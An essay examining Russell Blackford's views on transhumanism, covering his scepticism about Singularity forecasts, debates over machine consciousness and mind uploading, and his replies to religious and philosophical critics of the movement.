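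Broderick bases part of his case on a calculation about hardware. A Japanese supercomputer had recently taken 40 minutes to simulate 1 per cent of one second of human brain activity. Forty minutes is 2,400 seconds, so a computer would need about 240,000 times as much power to simulate the whole brain in real time. That takes about eighteen doublings, or 27 years if power doubles every eighteen months, which Broderick rounds up to perhaps 30. He adds that electronic neurons could run a million times faster than ours, that a machine's memory need not fit inside a skull, and that AI might be able to rewrite its own code.

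The calculation shows when the hardware might be powerful enough, which is only part of the problem. Alexander Chislenko, in the discussion he shared with Brin, imagined giving a program as intelligent as a small insect a million times the memory and speed. The result, he wrote, would be "a lot of very fast insects". Someone would still have to find a better design. Broderick can reply that the brain is already a better design, and that engineers could copy it without fully understanding it. But then the date depends on how well they can scan a brain as well as on computer speed.

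In his more guarded introduction, Blackford starts from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that ever more capable machines would soon take over culture and intelligence, and that they would either replace us or be us in a new form. Blackford asks whether anything like this is plausible and urges caution. He cites the chapter by Stuart Armstrong and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who checked past predictions about AI and found that few had come true and that experts had done hardly better than anyone else. They recommend clearer models, testable predictions and less confidence.

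He then describes two bolder chapters. The futurist Michael Anissimov expects a sharp and rapid change, especially once AI systems join in AI research, and the neuroscientist Randal Koene expects uploading to become possible within a few decades. Blackford does not say who is right. The poor forecasting record he cites is a good reason to distrust anyone's date, and also to distrust confident claims that superintelligence is far away.

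### Could a machine have a mind?

Blackford asks whether a computer could be conscious. He allows that machines without any inner life might solve problems that have defeated us. Such machines might likewise surpass us at every intellectual task. But he thinks "much of the charm is lost" if they lack sensations, emotions and desires.

Blackford explains that most philosophers of mind believe thoughts and sensations depend on the brain, but nobody knows how the brain produces them. For example, we don't know which feature of your brain's organisation makes it true that you believe lions are carnivores. One answer is that the brain performs a kind of computation. If computation is all that matters, any system that performed the same computation would have the same mental states, whatever it was made of, and a computer organised in the right way could feel puzzled or want something just as you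 do.

Alternatively, something else about the brain might matter, such as its chemistry. Even the most accurate computer model of a tornado cannot knock down a house, because it contains no fast-moving air. A simulated brain might likewise lack whatever produces thought. The philosopher John Searle has argued for decades that processing information cannot by itself produce a mind. In his view, a computer's output is not about anything until someone with a mind interprets it.

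Two chapters of the anthology take opposite sides on machine consciousness. Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so a machine with the right organisation could be conscious. He says his opponents believe that only living things can be conscious. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci rejects that description. Pigliucci and Searle allow that some unknown non-biological system might have the same causal powers as a brain, and deny only that a digital computer could get them by processing information.

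Blackford notes that this concession leaves unexplained what is special about the brain. We know which physical process does the damage in a tornado, but he finds it much less clear why thought or sensation should need any particular material. This is something of a problem for Searle and Pigliucci, who need to explain what the missing ingredient is. But Chalmers's side also needs to explain why the right pattern of causes should feel like anything at all, in neurons or in silicon.

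### Would you survive an upload?

Even if an uploaded copy of your mind is conscious, it might not be you. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two ways uploading might happen. Doctors could gradually replace parts of your brain, or scan it and load the result into a computer. Some scans would destroy the original brain, so it matters a great deal whether you would survive.

Broderick is sympathetic to uploading but does not think this question is settled. If you agreed to die in exchange for a dozen perfect copies with all your memories, each copy would be convinced that it was you, but Broderick admits that you might well refuse the offer. He suggests that the puzzle may not matter in practice, since people who believe they will survive will buy the service, and their copies will have no reason to regret it. But an upload would remember choosing the procedure and feel that it had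 worked even if the original person had died. Its satisfaction is therefore no better evidence than that of Agar's pod people, who are also glad of what happened to them.

Agar's chapter in the anthology tries to avoid the metaphysics. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares his argument, which he calls "Searle's Wager", to Pascal's wager about God. If Searle is right, anyone who undergoes a destructive scan dies and leaves behind a machine with no experiences. Agar thinks that people deciding whether to upload would lose more by dying than we do now, and would gain comparatively little if they survived.

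In an invented example of the wager, a woman could expect to live 1,000 more years in an ageless body, or 1,250 if she survived uploading. If she valued every year equally, she should upload only if her chance of surviving were above 80 per cent. A patient with a month to live, offered the same 1,250 years, should upload if the chance were above one in 15,000. Agar's argument is therefore much stronger for the healthy than for the dying, and Broderick's most persuasive example is a patient with an incurable disease. The reviewer adds that transhumanists may value life as an upload differently enough from Agar to reach another answer.

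In The Philosophers' Magazine, Blackford calls uploading an "extreme variation" on the idea of becoming posthuman. He already had reservations about it in 2006. His comparison between becoming posthuman and growing up works better for gradual replacement than for a destructive scan, because a child becomes an adult through a continuous life in one body, whereas the scan would kill the body and start a copy elsewhere.

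### Publishing forecasts he doubted

Despite these doubts, Blackford spent thirteen years editing a journal with close ties to transhumanism. In the 2009 guest post, he explained that he invited rigorous articles from the radicals to keep raising the standard of debate. His own writing had more modest goals, chiefly to defend the freedom to use science to improve human life.

Blackford complained in 2006 that opponents of enhancement argued so badly that he often had to supply criticisms himself to give transhumanist proposals a proper test. A weak statement of a radical idea is just as unhelpful, because refuting it doesn't refute the idea itself. Nobody can show what is wrong with vague promises, so they also suit a cult better than detailed arguments do.

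*Intelligence Unbound* follows a similar policy. Its editors printed Anissimov and Koene alongside sceptics such as Pigliucci and Agar, and included a chapter by Iain Thomson and James Bodington against living forever. By the reviewer's count, only ten of its 29 contributors listed academic affiliations in philosophy. Publishing outsiders can make a wild forecast seem respectable. But if experts have predicted AI no better than anyone else, editors have little reason to reject a forecast because its author lacks credentials, and would do better to ask for an argument that readers can check.

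### Progress in AI since he wrote

Blackford's last known statements about the Singularity date from 2013 or 2014, so they do not show what he thinks of recent AI. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which makes his doubts that superintelligence is near harder to share. This progress is weaker evidence that superintelligence would arrive suddenly, because machines could improve quickly for years without an intelligence explosion. It has little bearing on how technology will change human capacities. It has even less on uploading, because today's leading models learn from data and do not copy anyone's brain.

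Blackford's advice to enhance people gradually does not imply that AI will advance slowly. Rapid progress in AI would not refute the advice, but could make it harder to follow. If, within a few years, AI led to treatments that stopped ageing or greatly raised intelligence, people who wanted to go step by step would have to turn them down while others around them accepted.

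## Blackford's replies to the critics of transhumanism

Although Blackford doubts much of what transhumanists predict, he has often defended them against outsiders. His longest defence followed the June 2008 special issue of *The Global Spiral*, an online magazine of the Metanexus Institute. Metanexus had given Arizona State University a grant to study transhumanism, and the university organised two years of lectures, followed by a workshop in April 2008. The issue included five of the workshop papers. The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson edited the issue and wrote its introduction, *Engaging Transhumanism*.

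In *How to avoid a spiral of nonsense; or, the transhumanists strike back* (2009), Blackford complained that the organisers had spent large sums, much of it from the Templeton Foundation, without inviting any self-described transhumanists. Natasha Vita-More persuaded the magazine to run a second issue, for which ten transhumanists and sympathisers agreed to write replies. Blackford replied to the paper by Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian.

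He had already reviewed the first issue on his blog, one article at a time. Tirosh-Samuelson had accused transhumanists of ridiculing their critics, and his posts gave her accusation some support, since he called one paper "totally useless" and its author confused. He later admitted that he might have been too disdainful in responding to disdain.

### Naivety about progress

Peters distinguishes two kinds of future. *Futurum* is a future that grows out of the present, while *adventus* is one that only God can bring about. Transhumanists count on *futurum*, so Peters thinks they must believe in progress, by which he means that nature and culture have a built-in tendency to get better. He considers this belief naive because people persistently turn good things to evil ends. His example is the computer virus, which people write purely to destroy.

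In *Trite Truths About Technology*, Blackford agrees that most transhumanists expect the future to develop from the present through natural causes. But he denies that this commits them to a doctrine of progress, since someone can expect technology to transform society and still fear that the result will be terrible. Transhumanists have to believe that enhancement is possible, but they can believe that it might never happen or might go badly.

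This defeats the argument as Peters states it, though some transhumanists do hold the belief he attacks. James Hughes, a transhumanist, wrote in 2010 that the movement was torn between "Enlightenment faith in inevitable progress" and an awareness that humanity might have no future. He thought a scientific outlook supported only the uncertainty.

Blackford also thinks Peters is too gloomy about human nature. He points out that most computer users regard the people who write viruses as pests, that human beings are inclined to sympathy and cooperation as well as malice, and that self-interest is no sin when pursued within fair limits. This is true, but one programmer can damage a great many computers. If enhancement technologies gave individuals similar power, a few malicious people would be enough to justify Peters's concern.

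Blackford includes this danger among six "trite truths" about technology that he thinks everyone should accept. He takes four from the philosopher Don Ihde: new technologies involve trade-offs; they develop in unexpected ways and people find unexpected uses for them; implants have drawbacks and wear out; and predictions about technology are unreliable. The fifth, which he adds in response to Peters, is that people will sometimes use new technologies maliciously and will usually use them for their own benefit. The sixth, adapted from the literary critic Katherine Hayles, is that science fiction can help us think about the future, though other things can too.

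Ihde's paper, *Of Which Human Are We Post?*, makes some of these truths less trite than they sound in summary. Ihde reports that his own advanced digital hearing aids cannot suppress the background noise at a dinner party. Replacement joints must themselves be replaced after seven years or more, and each operation removes more bone. He thinks people who dream of enhancement want magic, a technology that gives them the power they desire without drawbacks. Blackford replies that these difficulties are no reason to give up, just as our inability to fly as gracefully as birds was no reason to give up on aeroplanes.

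In his formal reply, Blackford says that transhumanists probably leave the trite truths unstated because they are obvious. He had been more candid on his blog, where he wrote that many transhumanists lose sight of Ihde's points from time to time. Truisms are also easier to accept than to plan around, since someone who expects to live for a thousand years with implants that last seven years would need well over a hundred replacements.

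Hayles objects to transhumanists' individualism. In *Wrestling with Transhumanism*, she argues that every version of transhumanism strips away social context. She complains, for example, that Bostrom wants treatments for ageing to be widely available but does not consider what they would do to population or resources. She contrasts this with Nancy Kress's story "Beggars in Spain", in which genetic engineers create children who never sleep. The Sleepless have a third more time to study and work, so they pull ahead, and everyone else comes to resent them.

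In *Hayles shadow-boxes with transhumanism* (2008), Blackford answered that Hayles never shows that all transhumanists think this way. Many, especially in Europe, are socialists or social democrats. He had met some on an early email list who seemed "heartless" about the poor, but he knew others who worried a great deal about unequal access. He also pointed out that science fiction writers have a motive to make technology go wrong, because their plots often need danger.

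Blackford is right that Hayles generalises too far. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, reproduces a list of transhumanist values in which Bostrom makes wide access a basic condition of the project. But listing access as a condition does not explain how to achieve it, and Kress's story describes a plausible way for a society to divide even if nobody intends harm.

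### Will churches stand in the way?

Peters thinks transhumanists are also mistaken to expect religious opposition. He quotes God's promises in Isaiah and Revelation to make things new, and points out that Christian hospitals use advanced technology. In his view, a theologian who criticised transhumanists would be denying that technology can achieve a transformation only God can bring about, rather than defending the past.

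Blackford replies that nobody doubts that Christianity has room for change, since even fundamentalists hope to be born again. He argues that what matters for transhumanists is which religious views have political influence, whether or not those views are good theology. His examples are religious opposition to anaesthesia and to the contraceptive pill. He gives no source for the first, but for the second he can point to the 1968 papal encyclical *Humanae Vitae* and to the Catholic Church, which still considers contraception a sin. The Pill is also the more relevant example because, like an enhancement, it alters a healthy body.

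Surveys and later writing mostly support Blackford's view of religious attitudes. Hughes reports a pilot survey of 430 people in which a third of the atheists and agnostics supported uploading, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of firm believers in God. In *Transhumanism*, an article for a Christian science journal, Winyard (2020) objects that transhumanism would overturn moral and physical boundaries that God has set. Juicy Ecumenism's *How Should Christians Respond to Transhumanism?* (2025) reports the similarly hostile criticism that transhumanism "confuses progress with redemption".

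Disapproval does not always lead to a ban, however, and some believers are themselves transhumanists. About a quarter of the transhumanists in another survey that Hughes describes were religious or spiritual, and Mormon transhumanists formed an association in 2006. Peters may well be right about what Christianity allows, but that gives transhumanists little protection against Christians who interpret it differently.

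### Monsters and objects

In 2006 the Wikipedia article that Blackford was helping to maintain included what it called the "Frankenstein argument". The activist Jeremy Rifkin and the biologist Stuart Newman oppose genetically engineering humans because they fear it will blur the boundary between people and artefacts. At the extreme, critics imagine scientists making "monsters", such as clones or human-animal hybrids, and society enslaving them.

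Blackford replied that September that he could not see what was wrong with blurring the boundary. IVF babies owe their existence to technology, he noted, and he would probably have died as a child if surgeons had not taken out his appendix. He argued that we owe people concern and respect because they can suffer and reason, and perhaps because we form bonds with one another. How their parents conceived them makes no difference. In his view, we dehumanise people when we enslave, starve or torture them, or treat them as unable to make their own choices. He thought that critics who fear we will create slaves should oppose enslaving anyone.

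But someone's origin can affect how others treat her, even if it shouldn't. Blackford accepts this in the case of unique non-human persons, such as "pig-men" or "cheetah girls", and he opposes creating them because they might be condemned to loneliness. He thinks a clone, by contrast, would simply be a human child.

Blackford's objection to pig-men runs into the non-identity problem, since a pig-man could not have existed in any other form. He therefore needs another principle, perhaps that it is wrong to create someone who will predictably be miserable. Opponents of cloning could appeal to the same principle, but they would have to show that clones would be miserable.

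The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy offered a more abstract version of the fear in *The Global Spiral*. He argued that human beings can redesign themselves only by first reducing themselves to objects: "No raising up can occur without a concomitant lowering". In *Dupuy's "anti-humanism" paper* (2008), Blackford replied that "object" can mean either anything we can act on and change, or a thing without feelings, reason or moral importance. A man who diets or reads a book about overcoming shyness treats himself as an object only in the first sense.

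That answers what Dupuy wrote, but a commenter on the post, apparently Greg Egan, found a better argument behind it. He thought the power to rewrite our whole mental and ethical outlook would be nothing like dieting, and that anyone who did not fear it had probably not thought about it properly. He compared it to standing in a minefield where 1 per cent of the paths are safe and nobody has a map. He did not want a permanent ban, and described himself as more for such technology than against it. Blackford's dieter example does not address this worry, but he takes it much more seriously in his later work on transformative choices.

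### Hatred of humanity

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller questions transhumanists' motives. Writing in 2014 about their hopes for the future of sex, he repeatedly accused them of "contempt for the body". He also suspected that the Marquis de Sade's philosophy rested on hatred of the whole human race, and was "not entirely sure" that transhumanism did not rest on the same hatred.

In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford concedes that some of the writers Hauskeller quotes sound contemptuous of flesh and blood. But he thinks most of what angers Hauskeller is much milder, and that critics are too quick to treat dissatisfaction as hatred. The political theorist Peter Berkowitz saw hatred of the human condition in Nietzsche's hope that people might rise above revenge. Blackford replies that hatred is intense and destructive hostility towards a person or group, and that wishing people were less vengeful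 does not fit that definition. He prefers the example of LeRoy Walters and Julie Gage Palmer, who wrote in 1997 that they were dissatisfied with human violence and hoped genetic intervention might moderate it, though they did not expect to make anyone perfect.

These examples show that people can want to change human nature without hating humanity. But Hauskeller's suspicion was about transhumanism as a philosophy, and kind people can support a philosophy in which human beings have little value. Ted Chu, who sees human happiness as only a means, would have been better evidence for the charge than Sade. Blackford rejects Chu's view and wants to slow ageing for the good of the people who age.

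### Does the defence protect too much?

Blackford most often complains that critics attack one version of transhumanism and miss its essential idea, that some technological enhancement is desirable. He accepts that critics may challenge that idea or criticise the views of particular transhumanists, but he objects when they combine the views of a few writers and claim to have refuted transhumanism itself.

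Blackford had good reason to object to Tirosh-Samuelson's conclusion that transhumanists are critical of environmentalism and its respect for other species. She relied heavily on Simon Young's book *Designer Evolution*, which, according to Blackford, most of the transhumanists he knew disliked. In any case, people who want longer lives can also want to protect old forests.

The complaint is weaker for uploading, which Blackford describes as controversial within the movement. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005 and received more than 1,100 responses. Hughes reports that 78 per cent would consider uploading if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person. They may not have thought it would work, but critics who discuss uploading are addressing something most respondents were willing to consider. The survey also found that 80 per cent thought it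 would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer, and 92 per cent thought it would be good if they could become many times more intelligent.

Transhumanism's defenders disagreed about what its critics had missed. Max More replied to Ihde in *True Transhumanism*, where he, like Blackford, complained of straw men and said that transhumanists seek improvement without expecting perfection. But More's definition of transhumanism includes continuing and accelerating the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. A critic of that ambition would therefore be addressing transhumanism as More defines it, though not the idea Blackford considers essential.

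Blackford also applies a different standard to religion than to transhumanism. When Peters defends Christianity by describing the theology he thinks correct, Blackford answers that the views with real influence matter more. By the same reasoning, critics of transhumanism have good reason to criticise a crude version if it is popular, provided they make clear which version they mean. Blackford comes close to granting this when he says that Tirosh-Samuelson's account may fit "popular transhumanism".

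In *Transhumanist theology* (2008), he goes further and argues that Peters's position cannot be a critique of the movement, because someone inside the movement could hold it. That does not follow, since members can criticise what most of their fellow members believe. Blackford invited Peters to become a friendly critic, and Peters has since moved in that direction without giving up his main objection to the movement. Peters (2020) called himself "a transhumanist sympathizer" while still warning that sin might turn technology to destruction. By 2024 he was asking what a "Transhumanist Christianity" might look like, but he still insisted on realism about original sin.

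The essential idea is hard to refute partly because it allows for limits that need investigation. If a critic shows that some enhancement is dangerous, Blackford can say that she has found one of the limits. Even Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, accepts the idea. This makes it less impressive that Blackford has never met a promising argument against it. Someone who thinks we should accept our natural capacities as a gift would reject the idea, so it has some content, but it doesn't settle most of the serious disagreements.

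One of these is about progress. Frodeman (2020), in *Blank and Pitiless*, says that transhumanists ignore whether the West's Enlightenment idea of progress still makes sense. He doubts the sociologist Steve Fuller's confidence that we can adopt new technologies without knowing where they will lead and fix any problems afterwards. Blackford does not share that confidence, and he can defend a drug that improves memory without believing that civilisation is advancing. But if everyone took the drug, each person might be glad of her better memory while employers came to expect more of everyone.
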